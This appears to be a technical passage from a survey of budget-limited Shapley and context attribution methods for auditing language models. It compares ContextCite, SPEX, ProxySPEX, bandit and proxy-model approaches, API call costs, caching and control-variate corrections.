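The second result is inconclusive, and a small audit can easily produce it. If a report describes it as "no significant influence", a model will look better when the audit uses fewer calls.

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests to show that a value lies in the permitted range, which runs from the negative of the threshold to the threshold. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether a 90% interval lies inside that range. Suppose a protected attribute has a true Shapley value of 0, its contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.01. With 271 draws, the interval is exactly as wide as the permitted range, so the test almost never succeeds. A 90% chance of success takes about 1,080 draws, or 2,160 calls if the auditor samples only that feature. Waudby-Smith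 and Ramdas show how to turn a confidence sequence into a test against a threshold, which lets the auditor stop as soon as the interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside the permitted range.

If none of the draws shows any change, the auditor can bound the feature's effect more simply, without the normal approximation. A feature that changed the score in at least 1% of contexts would have less than a 5% chance of showing no change in 300 draws. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the feature's Shapley value is therefore at most 0.01 in size, with 95% confidence.

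Even a Shapley value shown to be close to 0 can result from positive and negative effects that cancel. The auditor can rule this out by applying the same test to the average absolute contribution, which ignores the direction of each effect and needs no further draws.

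## What studies on language models spent and found

Showing that a single feature has a negligible effect can take over a thousand draws. Studies of language models rarely use that many on one feature. For inputs with about a hundred features, they make between 32 and more than 30,000 model calls. They also judge success differently from the benchmarks with exact Shapley values, usually by whether the attributions predict what the model does when parts of the input are missing.

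### Sparse surrogates for context

*ContextCite* set the pattern for low-budget audits of retrieved text. It follows LIME, a 2016 method that fits a sparse linear function to a model's behaviour around one input, and applies the idea to the sentences of a prompt:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly, so that each sentence stays in with probability 1/2.
2. Run the model on each coalition and record the probability p of the original response.
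3. Convert p to log-odds, g = ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear fit better.
4. Fit a linear function with LASSO and use its coefficients as attributions.

LASSO is a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{b,w}\ \frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\Big(g(S_t)-b-\sum_{i\in S_t}w_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|$$

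In one example, attributing a response to a context of 98 sentences took only 32 calls to the model. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 scores, but LASSO can find the important ones if there are few of them. Here two sentences accounted for most of the response, and their effects on the log-odds were roughly additive.

The evidence that few sentences matter comes from counting the sentences whose individual removal changes the probability of the response at least twofold. This leave-one-out test misses sentences that duplicate each other. If ten of the 98 sentences contain the same evidence, a uniform mask removes all ten in one of 1,024 draws on average, so there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 calls removes them all. The calls then never show how the probability changes without that evidence, and all ten sentences get a coefficient near zero. A zero from a sparse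 surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a sentence.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A linear surrogate also misses effects that depend on combinations of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of "never fails" in a film review. Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails". They write v as a weighted sum of the same Fourier functions that OddSHAP uses, with one term for each of the 2^n sets of features.

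SPEX assumes that only a few of these terms are large. It chooses masks that sort the terms into 2^b groups, so that it can compute the sum of each group from the scores. It then repeats the measurement with shifted masks, which flip the sign of each term in a pattern that depends on the features in T. If a group contains only one large term, the pattern identifies that term, just as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line.

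For 93 to 215 features, SPEX uses three groupings and 41 versions of the masks. With b = 8, the setting in the main experiments, this takes 3 · 256 · 41 = 31,488 calls. With b = 6 it takes 7,872. A later paper by an overlapping team gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for a hundred features.

The calls revealed real dependencies. In a context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another test, Llama 3.2 3B answered a trick version of the trolley problem correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which was irrelevant to the puzzle, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

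Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by about a factor of ten at equal predictive accuracy. They had noticed that interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. For the largest interactions in two tasks, on average more than 80% of the combinations left after dropping one member were also among the largest. Ensembles of decision trees pick up this structure easily because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX has four steps:

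1. Draw coalitions uniformly and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores, choosing the settings by cross-validation.
3. Extract the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tasks.
4. Re-estimate the size of these terms by regression on the original scores, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The number of calls follows the rule m = α·n·log₂(n). For n = 100, log₂(n) is 6.64, which gives these budgets:

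| α | Calls | Time at one second per call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,329 | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 2,658 | 44 minutes |
| 6 | 3,986 | 66 minutes |
| 8 | 5,315 | 89 minutes |

The rule is a heuristic that takes its n log n form from the theory of recovering sparse signals, which does not directly apply here. On four datasets with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. The gap widened as α increased because LASSO stopped improving. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets.

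The trees did poorly in simulations where groups of five features interacted but no smaller subsets of them did. Uniform masks also have a limit that no surrogate can fix. If a hidden instruction works only when ten particular words are all present, only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten. At α = 2, the effect would appear about once in an audit of a hundred words.

### Budgets of a hundred calls or fewer

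Auditors can also save calls by searching only for the most influential passages. TracLLM, a 2025 framework by Wang, Zou and colleagues for tracing answers through long contexts, scores groups of passages, keeps the best groups, splits them and repeats until single passages remain. If each round scores ten groups and keeps five, a hundred passages take about five rounds and 50 group scores. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. Duplicated evidence is again the risk. If a group's score is the effect of removing it, and two copies of the same evidence are in different groups, both groups score zero and the search may discard them in the first round.

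Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier scores to guide the choice of masks. Their method maintains a probability distribution over the weights of an additive surrogate. In each round, it draws a set of weights from this distribution, keeps only the sentences with positive weights, runs the model and updates the distribution. A sentence with an uncertain weight is included in some rounds and left out of others, so the method continues to test it.

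The next table shows how much removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the average log-probability of the response. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, and the questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Calls | Top 1, bandit | Top 1, KernelSHAP | Top 3, bandit | Top 3, KernelSHAP | Top 5, bandit | Top 5, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
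| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.617 | 0.362 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

The bandit method has a large advantage at 20 calls, which are too few to determine KernelSHAP's coefficients if the context has more than about 20 sentences. By 100 calls, KernelSHAP does better for the top three and top five sentences. The bandit method stops improving at about 60 calls, possibly because it keeps choosing similar masks once it has settled on the helpful sentences. In a test on 200 questions with at most 40 sentences each, annotators had marked the bandit method's top sentence after 40 calls as evidence for 78% of the questions, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP.

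*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses a number of samples that grows slightly faster than the number of features, n, in one of its best settings. The paper describes the growth as logarithmic in n, which would greatly reduce the number of samples, and gives the formula N = c·log K. However, it sets both c and K from n. This setting uses c = n and K = 2√n, so a hundred features require 100 · ln 20, or about 300 samples, if the logarithm is natural.

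The tests of RoPE-LIME's sampling plan used small inputs, mostly of 2 to 11 sentences. The plan agreed with human labels of the supporting sentences better than leave-one-out did. For inputs of 9 to 11 sentences, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.46, against 0.27 for leave-one-out. These figures come from the best of several settings, chosen on the same examples used to score them. For inputs of 12 or more sentences, the best setting scored 0.69 and the runner-up 0.48, but there were only 24 examples, so part of the lead may be luck. RoPE-LIME also scores the masked inputs on a smaller open model, so its attributions describe that model directly and the audited one only by inference.

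Coarser questions take fewer model calls. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model that reads images and text relied on the text. They averaged the Shapley values of all text features and of all image features separately, then combined the two averages into one score. KernelSHAP's scores from 200 calls correlated above 0.99 with its scores from 1,500 calls, which are themselves estimates. Because averaging cancels many errors in individual features, the result supports using 200 calls to compare text with image but not to rank the words.

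### Why these scores do not measure Shapley accuracy

The studies used different tests as well as different budgets:

| Study | Features | Calls per input | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextCite*, one example | 98 | 32 | Predicting masked outputs |
| Kang and colleagues | 93 to 215 | 31,488 | Predicting uniformly masked outputs |
| Butler and colleagues, HotpotQA | 64 to 128 | 768 to 7,168 | Predicting uniformly masked outputs |
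| Pan and colleagues, labelled set | up to 40 | 40 | Finding human-labelled evidence |
| Picov and Goru, HotpotQA | 2 to about 13 | up to about 35 | Finding human-labelled evidence |

None of these tests measures distance from the exact Shapley values, so their results can't be ranked together with those for Leverage SHAP or OddSHAP. Human labels mark the sentences a person would need, but a model may use others.

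The most common test is the faithfulness score. If f is the surrogate and v̄ is the average of v over all coalitions, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(f(S)-v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a constant prediction of v̄ scores 0. SPEX estimates the sums from 10,000 random masks per input, and ProxySPEX uses 1,000. Every coalition counts equally, so with 100 features about 96% of the masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, compared with 8% of KernelSHAP's draws.

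The choice of mask distribution changes what a linear surrogate estimates. Uniform masks include each feature independently of the others, so the best coefficient for feature i is the average score with i minus the average score without it, which is the Banzhaf value. LASSO on uniform masks estimates a slightly shrunken Banzhaf value, and more model calls will not make the estimate converge to the Shapley value.

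Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because it had scored below zero on faithfulness in the SPEX experiments. For HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, SHAP scored −0.31, while LIME (fitted with LASSO) and Banzhaf values both scored 0.53 and SPEX scored 0.63. For film reviews of more than a thousand words, SHAP scored −17.31. Exact Shapley values can also score below zero, so these scores don't necessarily mean that KernelSHAP failed.

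To predict a masked output from Shapley values, start at v(∅) and add the values of the features present. The prediction is then exact for the empty and full inputs, but nothing requires it to be close in between. In the three-passage example, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Starting from v(∅) = 0, they score 0.35. A regression that is free to choose its starting point begins at 0.2 and scores 0.67 with the same attributions. More overlap increases the gap:

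| Value function | Exact Shapley values, R² | Best additive fit to uniform masks, R² |
|---|---|---|
| A and B duplicate each other, C is separate | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Three identical passages worth 0.8 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Ten identical passages worth 0.8 | about −280 | 0.01 |

With ten identical passages, a typical mask keeps five, and the Shapley values predict a score of 0.4 for it when the true score is 0.8. The scores hardly vary across masks, so a constant would predict them far better. The Shapley values are still correct as shares of the total. SHAP can therefore score below zero while LASSO does well, even if both estimate their targets accurately. Sampling error probably also contributed in the longest reviews, where small errors in hundreds of coefficients add up.

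A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. Short formulas convert ProxySPEX's Fourier terms into Shapley values, but the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. Uniform masks mostly keep about half the features, so a sample of 5,315 masks over 100 features contains, on average, fewer than one that keeps fewer than 30 or more than 70. About 60% of the weight in each Shapley value therefore falls on coalition sizes where the surrogate has to extrapolate.

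A third test removes the top k features and measures the drop in the score, and it can reverse the order of the methods again. Pan and colleagues found that KernelSHAP did better than *ContextCite* on this test with HotpotQA and 40 calls, 0.475 against 0.429 for the top sentence, although SHAP was far behind LASSO on faithfulness. The budgets and recorded scores differed, so the change of test is not the only possible reason for the reversal. But the three passages show that the choice of k alone can change which method does better. At k = 1, the Shapley ranking removes A, which doesn't change the score because its duplicate B remains, while leave-one-out removes C for a drop of 0.1. At k = 2, the Shapley ranking removes A and B for a drop of 0.8, while leave-one-out removes C and one of the duplicates for a drop of 0.1.

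### A hundred adjectives and 1.4 million calls

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) gives an unusually full account of costs. The study measured how 100 common adjectives, inserted as instructions in a prompt, affect whether a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly. It used five questions per subject from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

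| Experiment | Calculation | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 100 adjectives | 285 questions × 200 coalitions | 57,000 |
| Prompt wording, 5 adjectives | 285 × 100 × 3 templates | 85,500 |
| Interactions, 5 adjectives | 285 × 100 × 5 conditions | 142,500 |
| Total | | 285,000 |

Testing five models takes 1,425,000 calls in total, or 16 days at one second per call. The follow-up experiments account for 80% of the calls, although five adjectives form only 32 coalitions. Scoring each coalition once would have taken less than a third of those follow-up calls. The extra calls were useful only to the extent that the models' answers varied.

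The main experiment has the opposite problem, with just two coalitions per coefficient. If an additive function leaves a residual variance R, and the coalitions follow KernelSHAP's usual sampling rule, the variance of one adjective's estimate on one question is roughly

$$\frac{10.25\,R}{m-n}$$

for n = 100. Suppose R = 0.09, the variance of an answer that is wrong 10% of the time. With m = 200, the standard error is then 0.096 on a single question. Averaged over 285 questions, it falls to 0.0057.

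Malmqvist ranks adjectives by their average *absolute* Shapley value, which counts effects in both directions, but noise also raises this average. Under the same assumptions, an adjective with no effect would average 0.077. The table shows how clearly real effects would stand out if an adjective had the same effect on every question.

| True effect | Average absolute estimate | Standard errors above pure noise | Signed average, in standard errors from 0 |
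|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.087 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.115 | 11 | 17.6 |

The budget is enough to find strong adjectives, such as "zany", which had an average Shapley value of −0.253 for DeepSeek-R1 in the follow-up experiment. For adjectives in the middle of the list, the ranking by absolute value is mostly noise, and Malmqvist acknowledges that these ranks are less certain. The signed average is much more sensitive, but it misses adjectives that help on some questions and hurt on others. An auditor would need about 1,670 coalitions per question, or 475,000 calls per model, to detect a consistent effect of 0.005 after correcting for testing a hundred adjectives.

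To support its list, the study ran significance tests on the ten highest-ranked adjectives for each model, and every p-value was below 0.001. These p-values are too small because the study used the same data to choose the adjectives and to test them. If the tests used absolute values, they would have rejected "no effect" even for pure noise.

Noise could also explain some of the other findings. For the same model, the rankings on MMLU and a second benchmark had almost no correlation (0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama-3-70B). Malmqvist concludes that influential words depend on the task, but two noisy rankings would also show little correlation. Splitting the coalitions for one benchmark in half and comparing the rankings from each half would help to distinguish these explanations. The correlation of 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, is harder to explain by independent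 noise.

In the follow-up experiment, some of o3's average values changed sign between prompt wordings, but these values were 0.002 or less in size. One question out of 285 equals 0.0035, so each value amounts to less than one question. The published code includes an optional step for correcting values above 1,000. A Shapley value for a score of 0 or 1 can't exceed 1 in size, so any such value would come from an unstable regression.

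### When the answers vary

Random answers add noise to the attributions. Naudot and colleagues show that they also break efficiency if the program requests a new answer every time the Shapley formula uses a coalition. The terms for each intermediate coalition normally cancel in the sum over all features. With separate answers, they don't cancel, so the attributions no longer add up to the recorded difference in output between the full and empty inputs.

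Storing one answer per coalition restores the exact total but doesn't make the individual attributions more accurate. For ten features, full enumeration and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each score, the errors relative to the average behaviour of the model are:

| Procedure | Calls | Error in one attribution | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored answer per coalition | 1,024 | 0.22σ | 1.41σ |
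| A new answer for every use | 10,240 | 0.22σ | 0.68σ |
| Ten answers per coalition, average stored | 10,240 | 0.07σ | 0.45σ |

The stored answers give attributions that add up exactly to a total, but that total depends on just two random answers. If the auditor can make ten times as many calls, averaging the answers for each coalition and storing the average is the best of these options.

A stored answer also hides how much the model's answers vary. Suppose a model refuses a loan in 60% of its answers to the full prompt and approves it in 40%. If the cache contains a refusal, the audit explains a refusal, and every rerun from the cache gives identical attributions. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is more consistent than it is. An auditor should at least repeat the full prompt several times and report how often the decision changed.

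In one paper's test, GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from 4 to 10 symptoms. Attributions computed from stored answers were closer than leave-one-out scores to attributions computed from new answers. Both sets of attributions were noisy, so this shows that they agree, not that they are accurate. The test also included a method that computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features and keeps every feature outside it. With a window of three, a hundred features take at most 784 model calls. However, the method has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because two copies of the same evidence both score zero if they are never in the same window.

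With too many features to score every coalition, the auditor must choose between repeating calls and trying new coalitions. Let τ² be the variance between coalitions in the terms that the estimator averages, and σ² the variance from random answers. If m calls cover m/r coalitions, with r answers each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{r\tau^2+\sigma^2}{m}$$

For a fixed number of calls, the variance is smallest at r = 1, with one answer per coalition. For τ = σ = 0.1 and 1,000 calls, using five answers per coalition triples the variance compared with 1,000 different coalitions. Repeats are more useful when one random draw affects many scores, as when the scores share a reference response. A few repeats are also useful for measuring σ.

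### When the interface returns only text

All these calculations depend on what the model's interface returns. *ContextCite* and the bandit method require the probability of a fixed response, and Pan and colleagues leave open the case where the interface returns only text. Closed models sometimes return enough information. Kang and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o mini a true-or-false question and used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

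If the interface returns only text, the auditor can record whether each answer contains the original decision, as 1 or 0. This is an unbiased but noisy measurement of the decision's probability. Suppose the probability averages 0.9 across coalitions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probabilities then have a variance of 0.01, while single yes-or-no answers have a variance of 0.09. An estimator whose error is proportional to this variance needs nine times as many calls to reach the same accuracy with the yes-or-no answers.

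Always taking the model's most likely answer removes most of the randomness but changes the value function. Suppose the scores of the three passages are probabilities, and the model gives the original answer whenever that answer's probability exceeds 0.5. The recorded score is then 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.5, and C gets 0, although C raises the probability by 0.1 in every coalition. Such an audit detects only passages that change the answer in some coalition.

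Longer answers rarely repeat the same wording. Naudot and colleagues instead compare answers by embedding similarity, which can change when only the phrasing changes and can stay high when one word reverses the decision. If the audit concerns a decision, it is safer to extract the decision from each answer and score that.

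## Lowering the cost of each call

Better estimators give more accurate results from the same number of calls. An auditor can also reduce the computation each call needs, either by reusing earlier computation so the model processes fewer tokens or by moving some of the work to a smaller model. Reusing computation leaves the attributions unchanged, but a smaller model's attributions differ from the large model's, so the auditor has to check or correct them.

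### What one call costs

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which a model reads, and output tokens, which it generates. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Fable 5.2, the company's leading public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, cost $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable, and OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, cost the same as Haiku.

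The table gives the cost of 1,000 calls, each with an input of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 200.

| Item | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 10 million tokens | $80 | $1.00 |
| Output, 0.2 million tokens | $8 | $0.10 |
| Total | $88 | $1.10 |
| Total at the batch rate | $44 | $0.55 |

The batch rate is for requests that can wait. It suits estimators that choose all their coalitions in advance, such as Leverage SHAP, but not adaptive ones such as ShapleyOG.

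The costs in the table apply when the auditor replaces masked text with a placeholder of the same length. Deleting the text instead would reduce the input cost from $80 to about $40, because KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and uniform masks all keep half the features on average. Output can cost more than input if the model reasons at length before answering. An extra 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call would add $80.

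Scoring a stored response avoids this cost, but the auditor then needs the probabilities of text that the model did not generate in that call. OpenAI can return log-probabilities with the model's own messages, which is enough to score a one-word answer but not a stored paragraph. For longer responses, the auditor usually needs a model with open weights.

### Reusing a shared prefix

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of reducing the compute that leave-one-out needs on open models. One of them, prefix caching, changes the scores only by rounding error. A left-to-right language model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two inputs begin with the same text, the model can compute the results for that text once and reuse them.

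Suppose there are n features of L tokens each, and the model has P parameters. Processing one token takes about 2P arithmetic operations, so leave-one-out takes 2PLn(n − 1) in total. When feature i is missing, the model can reuse its results for the i − 1 features before the gap and has to process only the n − i after it. The total falls to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}2PL(n-i)=PLn(n-1)$$

which is half as much. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times.

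Random masks benefit much less because their first gap usually comes early. If each feature has a 1/2 probability of being kept, a mask keeps one feature on average before the first gap, and the model must recompute everything after it. The next table shows what share of the input the model can reuse when there are a hundred features of equal length.

| Design | Stored input | Share reused |
|---|---|---|
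| Leave-one-out | full input | 50% |
| Permutation sampling | previous call | 49% |
| KernelSHAP | full input | 19% |
| Leverage SHAP | full input | 7% |
| Uniform masks | full input | 2% |
| 1,000 uniform masks, sorted by their openings | earlier masks | 9% |

Permutation sampling benefits from caching almost as much as leave-one-out does, because each call adds one feature to the previous input. On average, half of the features already present come before the new one, so their cached computation can be reused. With caching, a Leverage SHAP call takes 1.8 times as much compute as a permutation-sampling call. This reduces Leverage SHAP's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, at least on the Crime benchmark, where its squared error at 1,024 calls was less than a quarter of permutation sampling's.

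Commercial interfaces pass on some of the saving from caching. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store a Fable 5.2 prompt for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. For a prompt of a hundred 100-token sentences, the input tokens for leave-one-out would cost $8.00 without caching and $4.16 with it, if the interface can resume from the exact point where the missing sentence began. Permutation sampling would save only about 35% because it incurs the storage price for the new part of every input.

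The largest saving comes from text that the auditor never masks. If a prompt starts with 6,000 tokens of fixed instructions and the audit covers only the remaining 4,000, every call can reuse the instructions, no matter which tokens are masked. The input for 1,000 calls then costs about $33 instead of $80. Moving the instructions to the front to get this discount would change the prompt being audited.

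### Testing groups before their members

*AttriBoT* also reduces the number and length of the calls by testing groups of features first:

1. Remove one paragraph at a time and measure the drop in the response's log-probability.
2. Keep the paragraphs with the largest drops and discard the others.
3. Remove one sentence at a time from the shortened prompt.

For a prompt with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, leaving out each paragraph in turn takes 10 calls of 90 sentences each. If two paragraphs are kept, leaving out each of their sentences in turn takes 20 calls of 19 sentences each. The model processes 1,280 sentences in total, while ordinary leave-one-out needs 9,900, or 7.7 times as many. As prompts get longer, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph if the number of paragraphs kept is fixed.

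The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, which is good evidence that the assumption holds for ordinary prompts. It fails when the prompt contains duplicated evidence. As with TracLLM, the search may discard copies that are in different groups. If passages A and B are in the same paragraph, removing the paragraph lowers the score by 0.8, but each passage scores 0 in the final step. A paragraph with a high score and no influential sentences is therefore a sign of duplication.

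Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicates before the analysis. An auditor who wants to explain the original prompt can instead treat all copies of the same evidence as one feature and remove them together. The final scores also describe the shortened prompt, where a sentence may matter more because the discarded paragraphs no longer support it.

### Substituting a smaller model

A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the audited one. In *AttriBoT*, this proxy model scores the response that the larger model wrote, so it doesn't have to produce the same answer. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. The theoretical speed-up equals the ratio of parameters, which is about 9 for the larger proxy and 70 for the smaller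 one. Proxies from other families gave somewhat worse results.

The auditor can also use the proxy just to choose which sentences to test on the audited model. In prompts averaging 41 sentences, the ten chosen using the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the larger model. Testing these ten on the audited model can correct their scores, but the auditor never tests the influential sentences that the proxy left out.

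Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, with a reported 10% drop in mean average precision, which measures how near the top a ranking places the correct items. The correct items in that test were sentences that human annotators had marked as important. An audit depends instead on agreement with the audited model's own scores, and that agreement fell further.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested proxies across model families. The 12 models were seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers computed LIME and KernelSHAP explanations from 1,000 perturbed inputs per case, then used each model's explanations to predict the labels that other models gave to perturbed inputs. Fidelity is the share of these labels predicted correctly.

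The table gives the fidelity of Qwen explanations for GPT-4o. The film reviews have two possible labels, and the chemistry questions have four.

| Proxy | Reviews, LIME | Reviews, KernelSHAP | Chemistry, LIME | Chemistry, LIME, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 26% | 26% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 81% | 46% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen 3B | 86% | 83% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen 7B | 89% | 84% | 59% | 73% |
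| Qwen 14B | 86% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The smallest model fails completely on reviews. Its explanations predicted its own labels with 98.8% accuracy, probably because it gave nearly every perturbed review the same label. Reversing every prediction would raise its fidelity for GPT-4o from 26% to 74%, so even a useless explanation can score well on this measure. Qwen 7B's 89% is less impressive when compared with that 74%.

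Fidelity was also low on chemistry questions, even for proxies that did well on reviews. The last column includes only questions to which the proxy and GPT-4o gave the same answer. Fidelity is higher there, but still well below the 86% to 90% that the larger Qwen and Llama models reached when used to explain their own answers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues screen a proxy model before using it in place of the audited model. They compute explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs and accept the proxy if its average fidelity is at least 90% of the audited model's. They then use it only for inputs on which the two models agree. On average, 98.9% of the screening's acceptances were correct. The procedure reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%.

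The screening can take 50,000 calls to the audited model, which would cost $4,400 at the Fable price of $88 per thousand calls, so it saves money only if the auditor has many inputs to explain. Its stated 99% confidence is too high because the method recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after each input. The screening also tests whether a proxy's labels match the audited model's on perturbed inputs, but not whether their attributions match.

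### When open models can explain closed ones

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families agreed on attributions, mainly using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded the log-odds of the two answers and how much these changed when one sentence was removed. They left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because users could not get log-probabilities from those models, although a post on OpenAI's developer forum (*GPT-5.1/5.2*) describes getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

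Models with similar predictions did not necessarily have similar attributions. The median r² (the squared correlation between two models' scores) over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168. Between open and closed models, r² for attributions ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. Two closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters reached 0.826, the highest of any pair.

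Much of the agreement in predictions came from models getting the same easy questions right. The gap narrows or reverses when the comparison covers only prompts with the same correct answer:

| Prompts | Predictions, median r² | Attributions, median r² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
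| "No", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

High agreement between a proxy's predictions and the large model's on a mixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the proxy's attributions will transfer. Attributions agreed somewhat better when both models were right, which is a reason to check for that first, but even then the typical r² was only a little above 0.5.

The results look worse than those of *AttriBoT*, whose correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 correspond to r² values of 0.88 and 0.77. *AttriBoT* compared models of one family scoring the same written response, often on prompts where a few sentences accounted for most of the effect. Chlenski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63%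 for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Its confidence in the answer did not predict where its attributions would be reliable.

Inspecting the open model's internals did not help much either. Average attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on earlier tokens, were very similar across models (median r² of 0.904) but explained only about 0.2% of the variation in attributions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) got better results in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* by giving each attention head (a separate component that computes its own attention weights) a coefficient learned from masked inputs. Once trained, their method needs no further masked inputs to explain a new response, and they report that it matches methods that use many. It requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model it can serve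 only as another proxy.

### Correcting a proxy with the audited model

An auditor can use a proxy without trusting it, by measuring how far it departs from the audited model. The method is regression adjustment with a second language model as the surrogate, except that the auditor has to estimate the surrogate's attributions too. Let u(S) be the proxy's score and v(S) the audited model's. For any constant c,

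$$\phi_i(v)=c\,\phi_i(u)+\phi_i(v-cu)$$

The auditor estimates the first term from many calls to the proxy and the second from fewer coalitions, each scored by both models. If the proxy ignores an influential passage, the second term adds that passage's influence back into the estimate.

With the weights a_i(S) and sampling probabilities q(S) used earlier, let X = a_i(S)v(S)/q(S) and Y = a_i(S)u(S)/q(S) be the estimates from a single call to each model. With M proxy calls on coalitions S′ and m paired calls on independently drawn coalitions S, the estimator is

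$$\hat\phi_i=\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^{M}Y(S'_j)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big[X(S_t)-c\,Y(S_t)\big]$$

It is unbiased for any c fixed in advance. If X and Y have standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and correlation ρ, its variance is

$$\frac{c^2\sigma_Y^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_X^2+c^2\sigma_Y^2-2c\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{m}$$

Setting c = ρσ_X/σ_Y makes the second fraction as small as possible and gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\sigma_X^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{m}+\frac{\rho^2}{M}\right)$$

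This is a derivation from the standard control-variate result, and the figures below are calculations from it, not experimental findings.

Suppose a proxy call costs a fraction κ of a call to the audited model, and the budget would pay for B calls to the audited model alone. The paired calls use both models, so (1 + κ)m + κM = B. The best division of the budget gives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{B}\Big(\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1+\kappa)}+\rho\sqrt\kappa\Big)^2$$

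For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 and κ = 1/80, the price ratio between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 (used here only to illustrate prices). With $88, an auditor could make 1,000 calls to the larger model. The best alternative for the same money is about 803 paired calls and 14,900 further calls to the proxy, which reduces the variance to 29% of what the 1,000 calls would give. Reaching that accuracy with the larger model alone would take about 3,400 calls, or $303.

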